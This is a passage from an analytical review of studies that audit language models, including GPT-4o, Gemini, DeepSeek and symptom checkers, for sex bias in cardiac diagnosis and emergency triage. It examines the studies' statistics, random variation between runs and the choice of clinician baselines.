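Krieger and colleagues took the notes of 50 consecutive patients with cardiovascular disease from MIMIC-IV-Note, a database of anonymized hospital records. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses, 100 times per version. They treated the patient's discharge diagnosis as the correct answer and scored each response by that diagnosis's position in the list.

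In 39 of the notes, the patient's sex made no statistically significant difference. In eight, the correct diagnosis came lower on the woman's list, and in three it came lower on the man's. The table gives the average position, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Correct diagnosis | Female version | Male version | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | 9.11 | 6.23 | Women |
| Atrial flutter | 10.61 | 8.88 | Women |
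| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 | Women |
| STEMI | 2.75 | 2.02 | Women |
| Cardiomyopathy | 10.87 | 10.35 | Women |
| NSTEMI | 10.91 | 10.47 | Women |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.25 | 1.05 | Women |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 | Women |
| Pulmonary embolism (first note) | 1.42 | 1.98 | Men |
| Pulmonary embolism (second note) | 10.04 | 10.52 | Men |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | 1.43 | Men |

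The abstract lists coronary artery disease first among the conditions that GPT-4o diagnosed less accurately in women, but the average position of the diagnosis differed between the sexes by only 0.04 of a place (0.03 using the table's rounded positions). The printed confidence interval, 0.86 to 0.89, must be wrong because it excludes the estimate. A minus sign is probably missing, and an interval from −0.86 to 0.89 would mean that the average position could have been better in either sex. The researchers' test compares the whole distribution of positions, so it can find a difference even when the averages match.

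NSTEMI's average positions were above 10 on a list of ten, which suggests that the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as position 11. If so, NSTEMI was missing from at least 91 of the 100 lists for the woman and at least 47 of the 100 for the man. The model did worse with the woman, but it would have been unreliable for both patients.

The STEMI result is easier to interpret. The correct diagnosis usually ranked near the top for both sexes, but on average 0.7 places lower for the woman. Krieger and colleagues describe the effects as modest and did not test whether such a shift would delay care.

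The study gives good evidence that sex affects GPT-4o's list for some patients, but the eight-to-three split is weak evidence that the changes usually hurt women. If each of the 11 differences had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

The largest difference, for the aneurysm, may have some medical basis. These aneurysms are several times more common in men, so a careful doctor might also put one higher on a man's list. However, all 50 patients had cardiovascular disease, so the study measured only the benefit of suspecting it. A model that listed aneurysms for far too many men would still score well, because the study included no healthy men for whom false alarms could be counted.

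The discharge diagnosis is a safer label in this test than in the troponin example, because both versions of a note have the same label and a wrong one does not by itself favour either sex. But the 50 would not include women whose heart attacks the hospital never recognized, and a biased model might do the most harm when reading their notes.

### Anxiety on the list

Krieger and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women. It did so in four of the 11 notes in the table, the only ones they checked, so the article's figure of 36% is not a rate for all 50 notes.

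The paper overstates the result when it describes these women as more often misdiagnosed with anxiety instead of the heart condition. In the atrial fibrillation note, GPT-4o ranked the woman's correct diagnosis at 1.25 on average and anxiety at 6.48. Anxiety ranked higher for her than for the man (8.06), but far below the correct diagnosis. In the atrial flutter note, anxiety ranked above the correct diagnosis on average for both the woman (5.73) and the man (6.38). The same was true of the NSTEMI and cardiomyopathy notes. GPT-4o did rank anxiety higher for the women, but in three of the four notes it also ranked anxiety too high for the men.

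In an earlier study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on standardized written cases from across medicine. Krieger and colleagues, who adapted their prompts from that study, report that it found no consistent pattern in diagnostic accuracy by sex. They suggest that their result differs because they used real notes, a newer model and only cardiovascular patients. In their summary of the earlier study, they mention no comparison with clinicians.

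### Human bias, measured or assumed

Three articles claim that the GPT model repeats human bias, but the claim is an assumption in each. Zhang and colleagues write that their results mirror the disparities in clinical care, citing studies of stents and statin prescriptions in real patients, who differ in age and illness as well as sex. Achtari and colleagues cite a 1983 study of how 120 physicians assessed patients with headache or abdominal pain, not chest pain. Krieger and colleagues refer to the reinforcement of historical bias in their title and suggest that the model learned to link women's heart symptoms with anxiety from its training text, but they did not examine that text.

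This is plausible, but the model matches clinicians less closely than the articles imply. In New South Wales, women with a STEMI had angiography less often than men, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 recommended a test for everyone with a STEMI. Dutch hospitals prescribed beta-blockers more often to women than to men, but the model recommended them less often to women. The model's 35-point gap in unstable angina is about six times the gap among Schulman's doctors, who were judging different cases.

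A researcher could easily have measured a human baseline by giving doctors the unstable angina description, with the patient described as "female" for half of them and "male" for the other half. About 25 doctors per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point gap. Detecting a 6-point gap, like the one Schulman found, would take nearly 500 per version.

The Stanford trial in which GPT-4 advised doctors came closer to a direct comparison, because the doctors and the model were given the same patient case. If both showed the same gap between male and female patients, that would show they behave alike on those cases. This is enough for an auditor's human baseline, but it would not prove that the model learned its bias from doctors.

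### Retired models

These results come from models that OpenAI has replaced. Zhang and colleagues posted their article in November 2023. Achtari and colleagues submitted theirs the same month, so they probably tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of model retirement dates for developers, set October 23, 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o. The two later versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in their place. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026.

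Researchers can therefore no longer repeat most of these tests through OpenAI's standard service, and the current models may not have the same gaps. Some gaps already changed direction between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made too many of its invented patients women in four conditions. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both the old and new models before switching. A hospital that does this could include pairs of cardiac cases that differ only in the patient's sex.

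## Audits of 2026 that change only the patient's sex

The 2026 audits tested models newer than GPT-4, and one audit used more than 9,000 pairs of cases. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so an answer that changes with the patient's sex may have changed by chance. Several of these audits did not measure how often a model's answers vary when the question stays the same.

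### Fifty cases from Oxford

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases from 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps towards a diagnosis. They gave the cases to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Each model answered ten times per version at each of three temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the answers.)

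In the first experiment, the researchers left out the patient's sex and made the models guess it. At the middle temperature, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini about 36%. For cardiology, all four models answered "male" every time. In their discussion, the researchers write that the models often labelled cardiology as female, which contradicts their results.

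With 50 cases in 44 specialties, at least 38 specialties had only one case, so the cardiology result probably comes from one or two patients. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that real sex differences in disease rates can't explain unanimous answers, since a system that reflected those rates would vary its answers. But they asked for a single label rather than a rate, and, as with GPT-4o's invented patients, a model that always picks the likelier sex could answer "male" every time without overestimating the share of men.

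The second experiment also let the models abstain. GPT-4o mini abstained in every case, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%.

In the third experiment, which is the closest to clinical use, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. At the middle temperature, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% of pairs for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

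As background, Tsintsiper and colleagues cite the studies by Hannan, Clerc Liaudat and Daly of heart attacks, chest pain and angina. But they gave none of their own cases to clinicians, and they acknowledge that they did not link the models' answers to clinicians' decisions. The cited studies can't be used for comparison because they measured tests, referrals and procedures rather than lists of diagnoses. The audit therefore has no human baseline, and its conclusion that the models contain biases already documented in women's healthcare is an assumption.

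### Two lists for the same man

The audit also doesn't measure how much two lists for the same sex differ. The researchers would need that measurement to tell how much of the difference between the men's and women's lists comes from the patient's sex.

Their main measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, is the number of diagnoses that appear on both lists divided by the number of different diagnoses on the two lists together. These invented lists show how it works:

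| Rank | Man, first list | Woman | Man, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack | Heart attack | Heart attack |
| 2 | Unstable angina | Unstable angina | Unstable angina |
| 3 | Blood clot in the lung | Blood clot in the lung | Blood clot in the lung |
| 4 | Acid reflux | Acid reflux | Acid reflux |
| 5 | Pneumonia | Panic attack | Muscle strain |

The man's first list and the woman's list share four diagnoses out of six distinct ones across both lists, an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The man's two lists also have an overlap of 0.67, so the model changes its fifth diagnosis even when the patient stays the same. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the first comparison that the model listed panic because the patient was a woman. If the man's two lists had been identical (an overlap of 1), the lower overlap with the woman's list would be some evidence of an effect of sex.

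(The article's own example, in which two lists share four diagnoses out of five different ones and score 0.80, is impossible with lists of five.)

At the middle temperature, the average overlap between the male and female lists was 0.66 to 0.78. Among pairs that did not share all five diagnoses, the average was roughly 0.55 to 0.62, so these lists typically differed by one or two diagnoses.

Tsintsiper and colleagues reduced the random variation by combining ten answers into each list, but two diagnoses that are almost tied for fifth place can still swap. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50. The cases were the same at both settings, so the fall probably reflects added randomness more than a stronger effect of sex. At the lowest temperature, 54% to 66% of pairs still had different diagnoses, which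 could be an effect of sex or of the remaining randomness. Ten more answers to each male version would have helped to separate the two.

Krieger and colleagues had allowed for this variation by comparing 100 answers per version. They measured the position of the correct diagnosis, which is also more useful for a cardiac audit than the overlap score, because that score is the same whether heart attack or muscle strain is missing from the woman's list.

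### Why a flip rate can hide a sex gap

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the random variation directly. It tested a clinical agent, in which a language model works through a case in stages, from triage to prescribing, by running 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. In one case with raised troponin and ST depression, the agent recommended intensive care in one run but not in another.

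The rate at which a model's answers differed between repeated runs ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated these differences in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computers, but the answers of a model hosted by a provider still varied. An auditor therefore has to measure this variation in the audited system itself, at the settings that system will use.

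Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes when the patient's sex changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this number can mislead even when the auditor knows how much the model's answers vary at random. Suppose a model recommends an angiogram with probability *m* for a man and *w* for a woman. Two runs for the same man disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), and two runs for the same woman with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*). The expected flip rate between the man and the woman is the average of those two probabilities plus (*m* − *w*)².

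If the model recommends an angiogram for the man 60% of the time and for the woman 50% of the time, the same-sex flip rates are 48% and 50%, which average 49%, and the flip rate when the patient's sex changes is 50%. A sex gap of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, because the increase is the square of the gap (0.1² = 0.01).

Counting the flips in each direction reveals the gap. In 100 such pairs, the model would recommend the test only for the man in about 30 and only for the woman in about 20, which gives the 10-point gap. A flip rate no higher than the random variation is therefore not evidence that a model treats women and men equally.

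### Emergency triage in five models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each case gave the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The two cases in each pair differed in the patient's sex and invented first name. Five models, run at temperature zero, rated each case's urgency from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent).

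The researchers measured random variation only in Gemini, by submitting 500 cases twice. The rating changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). Another of their experiments gives an estimate for all five models. They removed the name, age, sex and pronouns from both versions of each case to test whether hiding the patient's identity reduces bias. This made the versions identical, so any remaining rating changes must be random.

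| Model | Flip rate, different sex and name | Flip rate, identical text | Flips against women for each flip against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column covers versions with different sexes and names. A flip against women means the woman got the less urgent rating.

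Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation. The flip rates clearly support this only for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano. In the other three models, ratings flipped between identical texts about as often as between texts that gave different sexes, or more often. The comparison is imperfect, because a case without the patient's age may be harder to rate consistently.

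DeepSeek nevertheless has the clearest bias of the five, which its flip rate alone does not show. Its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44), but were evenly balanced when the texts were identical.

Changing only the patient's name also caused flips, in 9.9% of DeepSeek's pairs and 18.5% of Gemini's. DeepSeek's flips were balanced when only the name changed, but went against women 1.57 times as often as against men when only the sex changed. Gemini's flips were balanced when only the sex changed, and went against women more often only when both the sex and name changed. The Gemini name test used a different provider from the main test, which may have added some flips.

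Both models had the largest imbalance for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.1, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8. The researchers had predicted before the tests that chest pain would be among the complaints with the largest differences, so they did not single it out from the eight categories after seeing the results. If chest pain made up about an eighth of the pairs, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 8% of the chest-pain pairs and the man in 1%. The other three models had no consistent imbalance for particular complaints.

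A less urgent rating for women may be correct. Among patients DeepSeek rated equally urgent, hospital admission rates for women and men were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. If women need admission less often than men with the same recorded details, a model can match admission rates within each rating only by rating women as less urgent. DeepSeek might then fail a test of equal treatment but pass one based on medical evidence. However, doctors decide who is admitted and may be biased themselves, and the researchers did not report this comparison separately for chest pain.

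Changing the prompt did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12, and it raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate in four of the five models and reduced agreement with the hospital's triage ratings in all five. But in the 2023 test of ChatGPT 3.5, asking for an explanation closed the gap in cardiac testing.

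### A model trained on human triage

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) comes closer to a human baseline. Researchers trained a language model to imitate triage decisions recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, then changed the patients' sex. According to Young and Matthews, the model gave the female versions lower-severity ratings about 2.1% more often.

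Young and Matthews describe their ratios of up to 2.15 as much larger than the French figure, but a ratio of flips can't be compared with a percentage of cases. Subtracting the flips against men from the flips against women gives a net tilt of about 4.4% of all pairs for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Gemini. If the French figure is in percentage points, Gemini's tilt is slightly smaller than that of the model trained on human decisions, and DeepSeek's is about twice that model's.

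That comparison is useful only if the French model imitates triage staff accurately. It may not, because it learned from written records, and nurses also respond to things the records may leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. The Bordeaux researchers warn that conclusions about bedside care would first require further checks, such as having clinicians triage the cases again without knowing the patient's sex.

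### The same headache at 25

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested one set of symptoms in June 2026. The patient had a constant two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong varied the patient's sex and age and collected 30 answers per version from each of three models, 630 in all. The table gives the share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency department.

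| Model | Men, 25 | Women, 25 | Men, 38 | Women, 38 | Men, 65 | Women, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

Random variation cannot plausibly explain Claude's difference at age 25 (29 of 30 men and 2 of 30 women). Gemini's difference at that age is less certain (P = 0.011, although the abstract gives all three as below 0.001). As in the 2023 ChatGPT test, the repeated answers make the percentages reliable only for this one description.

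Wong attributes the gap in emergency referrals to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure around the brain without a known cause), which is five to nine times as common in women. It mostly affects women of childbearing age, and doctors often manage it outside hospital. Gemini named it for every woman aged 25 or 38, but for only 77% of the men aged 25 and 27% of those aged 38. At 65, when the condition is rare, Gemini did not name it for any patient, and the gap disappeared.

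The explanation fits Gemini's results for 38-year-olds better than it fits the other results. Claude named the condition for all the 25-year-old men and women, yet sent nearly all the men to an emergency department. It also listed a tumour or other mass for 29 of the 30 men, so the advice may depend on whether the model still lists a dangerous alternative. But Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers for 25-year-old women and sent none of them to an emergency department. Because the models gave the diagnosis and the advice in the same answer, the study can't show that one caused the other. Wong could test this by fixing the diagnosis and changing only the patient's sex.

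Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, since this condition can permanently damage sight. No clinicians judged the case, so the study does not establish how many of the patients should have gone to an emergency department. Still, Wong is right that a model can correctly identify the most likely diagnosis and give the wrong advice, because urgency depends on how likely a dangerous condition is and how much harm a delay would do.

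The same problem could plausibly arise with chest pain, though Wong did not test it. Anxiety disorders are more common in women, so a model might pick anxiety as the most likely cause of a young woman's chest pain and tell her to stay at home, even though there is a small chance she is having a heart attack.

The chest pain results in *EQUITRIAGE* are consistent with this, but the age pattern is not. Across all complaints, Gemini's tilt against women was absent in patients aged 18 to 44 and strongest in those aged 65 or over. If the model were relying on how common heart disease is in each sex, the tilt should shrink with age, as women's risk catches up with men's.

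### Three symptom checkers

Many patients use online symptom checkers. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, tested Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI in March 2026. They entered the same four sets of symptoms for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. Two described an acute coronary syndrome, one with chest pressure and the other with fatigue, jaw ache, back pain, nausea and breathlessness instead.

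| Symptom checker | Chest pressure: John | Chest pressure: Jane | No chest pressure: John | No chest pressure: Jane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel (rank of heart attack) | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus (probability of acute coronary syndrome) | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Ada (rank and probability of heart attack) | 1st, 50% | 1st, 40% | 3rd, 6% | 5th, 3% |

The differences do not all disadvantage Jane. Isabel ranked heart attack lower for Jane than for John when the patient had chest pressure, but higher when the patient did not. Given symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, Ada ranked the clot first for John but heart attack first for Jane.

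Docus's explanations are the most revealing result, because an auditor who read only the one for Jane might think that Docus had allowed for women's symptoms, even though it gave her the lower probability. The explanation for John said that an acute coronary syndrome can cause jaw and back pain "especially in males", while the one for Jane described such unusual symptoms as occurring "especially in women". Docus also called immediate medical attention crucial for him and prompt evaluation important for her.

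Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case only once, always with John first, so they can't tell whether entering John again would have produced Jane's result. This matters most for Docus, which generates new text for each entry. They treat the findings as ideas for larger studies rather than proof of systematic bias, which seems right.

They also argue that a person using a symptom checker wants to know their own risk, which population figures alone can't provide. That is true, but sex can legitimately inform that estimate, as it does in pretest probability, so Ada's 6% and 3% might both be reasonable. Both of Ada's reports also listed heart attack with the same advice to seek emergency care, although it was further down Jane's list.

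### The newest models

Nobody seems to have published a paired cardiac test of models released in the second half of 2026. The nearest substitute is an audit of pain care, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Young and Matthews (2026), who also worked on EQUITRIAGE. In early November 2026 they tested 17 models, including Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October. They varied the patient's race and sex in 56 cases, and also measured how often each model changed its answer when given an identical case again.

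Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than repeating the same question (a median difference of half a percentage point). None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings were not consistently higher for either sex. The researchers also examined the direction and size of the differences. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise and could not rule out gaps of several percentage points.

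This is good evidence about pain ratings in those models, but it does not apply to chest pain. The six cases that the researchers wrote themselves include a broken thigh bone and a kidney stone, where the cause of the pain is fairly clear and the patient's sex gives a model little useful information. Sex does change the likely causes of undiagnosed chest pain, and DeepSeek and Gemini had been most strongly biased against women in those cases. None of these audits included a GPT-6 model.

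## Which clinician findings can serve as a baseline, and how to use them

None of the teams that tested language models on paired cardiac cases gave the same pairs to clinicians, so any comparison of those models with doctors has to use a figure from a study done for another purpose. How suitable that figure is as a baseline depends mostly on which factors were the same for the women and men in the study.

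| Clinician finding | Same for women and men | Sex gap (points) | Comparable AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales: PCI for STEMI (Kazi and colleagues) | Diagnosis | 15.6 | A hospital's rates before and after it adopts a system |
| Europe: angiography for stable angina (Daly and colleagues) | Cardiologist's diagnosis | 13 | Rates in cardiology clinics, before and after |
| Liverpool: angiography for angina (Crilly and colleagues) | Family doctor's diagnosis | 15 | Rates in family practices, before and after |
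| Switzerland: referral to a cardiologist (Clerc Liaudat and colleagues) | Complaint of chest pain | 9.2 | Rates in family practices, before and after |
| Western Australia: angiography (Sanfilippo and colleagues) | Complaint of chest pain | 6.2 | Rates in emergency departments, before and after |
| Edinburgh: heart attacks diagnosed (Shah and colleagues) | Suspected heart attack, single troponin threshold | 8 | A check of the labels behind a model |
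| United States: referral for catheterization (Schulman and colleagues) | Script, gown, test results | 5.9 | A paired test of cases with an abnormal stress test |
| United States: emergency department chosen (Centola and colleagues) | Script and ECG, but not race | 8 | A test that changes sex and race together |
| United States: correct answers before AI advice (Goh and colleagues) | Script and ECG, but not race | −16 | A test that changes sex and race together |
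| Surgeons: heart attack recognized (Guethoff and colleagues) | The whole written case | 23.6 | A paired test in which the system must name the diagnosis |

Hannan's New York study is not in the table because its odds ratio of 0.64 cannot be converted to percentage points without the men's rate.

Only the experiments by Schulman and Guethoff give a percentage-point gap between male and female patients with otherwise identical cases. Schulman's doctors took part in 1996 and 1997, and Guethoff's surgeons judged one patient after an operation. Neither experiment resembles a person typing "my chest hurts" into a chatbot, so there is no ready-made human baseline for that use.

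Some AI results have no counterpart in the table, such as the lists of diagnoses that Tsintsiper and colleagues compared and the urgency ratings in *EQUITRIAGE*.

### Why a registry gap and a paired gap don't mix

A gap between women's and men's care in registry data reflects both differences between the women and men who arrive and differences in how doctors treat similar patients. A paired test measures only how a system treats patients who are identical except for sex. An example with two invented hospitals shows how much the two measures can differ.

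| Invented figures | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Men at high risk | 70% | 50% |
| Women at high risk | 50% | 70% |
| Angiography if at high risk: men, women | 70%, 70% | 70%, 60% |
| Angiography if at low risk: men, women | 20%, 20% | 20%, 10% |
| Angiography overall: men, women | 55%, 45% | 45%, 45% |
| **Registry gap (points)** | **10** | **0** |
| **Paired gap (points)** | **0** | **10** |

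Doctors at hospital A ignore the patient's sex and still have a registry gap of 10 points, because more of their male patients are at high risk. Doctors at hospital B test a woman less often than an otherwise identical man, but the registry doesn't show this because their female patients are sicker.

Suppose an AI system has a paired gap of 5 points. Comparing this gap with the registry gaps would suggest, wrongly in both cases, that the system is less biased than the doctors at A and more biased than the doctors at B.

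Comparing women and men at the same risk level would give the correct answer at both hospitals, but real registries don't record everything that affects a patient's risk.

### How precise is Schulman's figure?

Schulman's experiment is the best-known candidate for a paired baseline. The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women, with 360 doctors per sex. The standard error of the gap is

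√(0.906 × 0.094 / 360 + 0.847 × 0.153 / 360) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.8 points, so the unadjusted 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 10.7 points.

Suppose a company tests its system on Schulman's cases, with enough runs to make its own sampling error negligible, and finds a gap of 3 points. The doctors' gap was 5.9 points, so the difference is 2.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 7.7. The doctors' true gap could therefore be smaller than the system's, and the company could not justifiably claim that its system is half as biased as doctors.

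With this baseline, the company could support its claim only if the system's gap were below 1.1 points, a threshold that assumes the gap is measured without error. If the system's gap were 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points, the combined margin would be about 5.2 points, and the 4.9-point difference from the baseline would not be statistically significant. Reliably distinguishing a 3-point gap from a 5.9-point gap (with 80% power) would take about 2,000 doctors per sex.

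The weaker claim that a system is "not significantly worse than doctors" is too easy to support. Against Schulman's figure, any gap up to 10.7 points would qualify. If the study had found the same rates with only 50 doctors per sex, the limit would rise to nearly 19 points, so a company could make the claim easier to support by choosing a smaller study of doctors. An auditor should require the company to show that the system's gap is below the doctors', or within a margin fixed in advance.

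The interval of 1.1 to 10.7 also does not account for the small number of actors. The 5.9-point gap is an average of zero for white patients and about 12 points for Black patients (13 if calculated from the rounded rates). A system with a 3-point gap in both groups would be more biased against white women than Schulman's doctors were, and less biased against Black women.

Guethoff's gap of 23.6 points is larger but even less precise. If about half of the 205 surgeons saw each version, the interval runs from roughly 10 to 37 points.

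### Does selective publication inflate the baseline?

The borrowed figure could also be too high because studies that find a difference are easier to publish. The scoping review by Veenhuizen and O'Malley, published in *PLOS ONE* in September 2026, gives some reason for concern, since it found a significant difference in treatment in 33 of 38 retrospective studies (87%) from across medicine. The share was similar with and without statistical adjustment, with a difference found in 25 of the 29 studies that had a multivariate analysis and 8 of the 9 that did not.

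The search probably favoured positive results. Veenhuizen and O'Malley searched two databases for terms such as "gender bias", "sexism" and "sex disparities". Researchers who compare women and men and find no difference have less reason to use those words, so the search could miss even published null results. The review reports no test for publication bias. Veenhuizen and O'Malley argue that a few more records would hardly change the pattern because the findings were so consistent across specialties, but this holds only if the missing studies resemble the ones they found.

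Selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. If women and men were treated alike everywhere, about 5% of studies would still find a significant difference by chance. It would take about 660 studies to produce 33 such findings, and more than 600 null results would have to be unpublished or overlooked. This establishes that differences in treatment exist, but not that doctors caused them or that they all disadvantage women. In one of the studies, for example, women with dementia were more likely than men to receive drugs for it.

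Counting significant results is a crude method. Veenhuizen and O'Malley's table lists an odds ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) for a heart-rhythm procedure as a decrease for women, and one of 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) for angiography after an NSTEMI as no effect. The second estimate is slightly further from 1 but less precise.

For an audit, the bigger danger is that selective publication exaggerates the gap. If the true gap were 3 points, an experiment with Schulman's sample size would need an observed gap of about 4.8 points to reach significance. Fewer than a quarter of such experiments would reach it, and their average gap would be about 6 points. If journals published only these, readers would think doctors were twice as biased as they are, and a system with a 5-point gap would seem less biased than doctors although it was more biased.

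Whether this happened to Schulman's figure is unknown. An experiment with 720 doctors might well have been published whatever the result. Null and reverse results do get published, including those from the study of German family practices, which showed no clear gap in referrals, and the Stanford trial, in which doctors did better with the Black woman. Large registries are less exposed to this problem because the sampling error is small with 29,000 admissions, but their researchers can still choose which outcomes and adjustments to report.

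AI audits face the same pressure to report a sex difference, since evidence that a chatbot dismisses women's heart attacks attracts more attention than a finding of no consistent difference. The published differences for both doctors and AI may therefore be inflated by different amounts, and nobody can correct for that afterwards. A study can avoid this problem by testing clinicians and the AI system on the same cases and committing in advance to publish both results.

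### One audit, four yardsticks

Suppose an auditor has done such a study on a system that recommends whether a patient with chest pain should have further heart tests. Half the cases describe only symptoms, and the other half add a clearly abnormal stress test. The figures below are invented. The auditor has enough answers to ignore sampling error, and a result within 3 points of the yardstick passes.

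| Invented figures | Symptoms only | Abnormal stress test |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends tests: men, women | 70%, 58% | 90%, 84% |
| **System's sex gap (points)** | **12** | **6** |
| Equal treatment | 0: fails | 0: fails |
| Clinicians on the same cases | At most 18: passes | At most 2: fails |
| Medical evidence | 15: passes | 0: fails |
| Hospital records | 14: passes | 18: fails, gap too small |

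In the symptom-only cases, the system fails only the equal-treatment yardstick. That failure is not very informative, because the evidence supports some difference when only the symptoms are known. The figure of 15 would come from applying a particular guideline to each case, so a different guideline could change the verdict.

After an abnormal stress test, the patient's sex should matter much less to the decision about further testing. In this example, the evidence supports further testing for 95% of both men and women. The system's recommendation rate is 5 percentage points too low for men and 11 points too low for women. Comparing only the gap between men and women would miss that the system recommends too few tests for men. It would also give a perfect score to a system that never recommended a test for anyone.

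Hospital records are the most misleading baseline, because matching them would mean widening the system's gap between women and men in the cases where that gap is already hard to justify.

Pooling the two halves would hide the system's failure: its gap is larger than the clinicians' in the cases where a gap isn't defensible. Its gap is smaller in the cases where one is defensible, which brings its average down to 9 points, compared with 10 for the clinicians. A single overall figure would therefore make the system look slightly less biased than doctors.

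Where good medical evidence exists, it is the best standard for deciding whether the system passes, and it often supports treating men and women the same once their test results are known. Comparing the system's answers with clinicians' answers shows whether patients would be better or worse off if a hospital adopted it.

### "No worse than doctors"

The argument for accepting a system that narrows the existing gap is that patients will see either doctors alone or doctors with the system, so if fewer women miss a test with the system, rejecting it leaves women worse off. No one prominent in the cardiac studies defends this argument, but Goh and colleagues come close, since they counted GPT-4's advice as a success because accuracy rose and the gap did not widen.

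The opposing view is that a gap among clinicians does not excuse a similar gap in AI. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) argues that AI systems learn from data that reflect past inequality, make bias harder to detect by presenting it as objective, and amplify it when their output becomes training data for later models. Sandle's *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (2026) draws a similar warning from the *PLOS ONE* review. In the review itself, Veenhuizen and O'Malley are more cautious, and write that the evidence does not consistently show whether the differences disadvantage either sex.

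The institute's medical example is a case in which GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher for a woman whose breathlessness came from a pulmonary embolism. This is concerning, but one case cannot show a general pattern. GPT-4o ranked pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis, lower for the man in both of Krieger's hospital notes where sex made a difference.

A stronger objection is that one system can repeat the same error in many hospitals. Suppose a doctor wrongly turns away 15% of women with heart disease and the system turns away 12%, so the system does better at the first visit. If the women who were turned away go to a second hospital, an independent doctor would again miss 15% of them, leaving about 2% of the original group undiagnosed. A second hospital with the same system might give all of them the same answer, leaving 12% undiagnosed. The real difference would be smaller,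 because some patients are hard for any doctor to diagnose and doctors' errors are therefore not fully independent.

On the other hand, a developer can correct one system everywhere at once, while doctors' habits change slowly. In the ten Scottish hospitals, the gap in angiography stayed at 20 percentage points after a better troponin test identified many more women with heart injury.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A hospital choosing between its present care and a new system needs to know the clinicians' gap to judge which is better. A developer deciding whether to fix a known error does not need it, because the error harms patients even if doctors make a bigger one.

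### The law in late 2026

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits sex discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The implementing rule, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers any "automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so it applies to printed risk tables as well as language models. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations that use the tools are responsible for complying.

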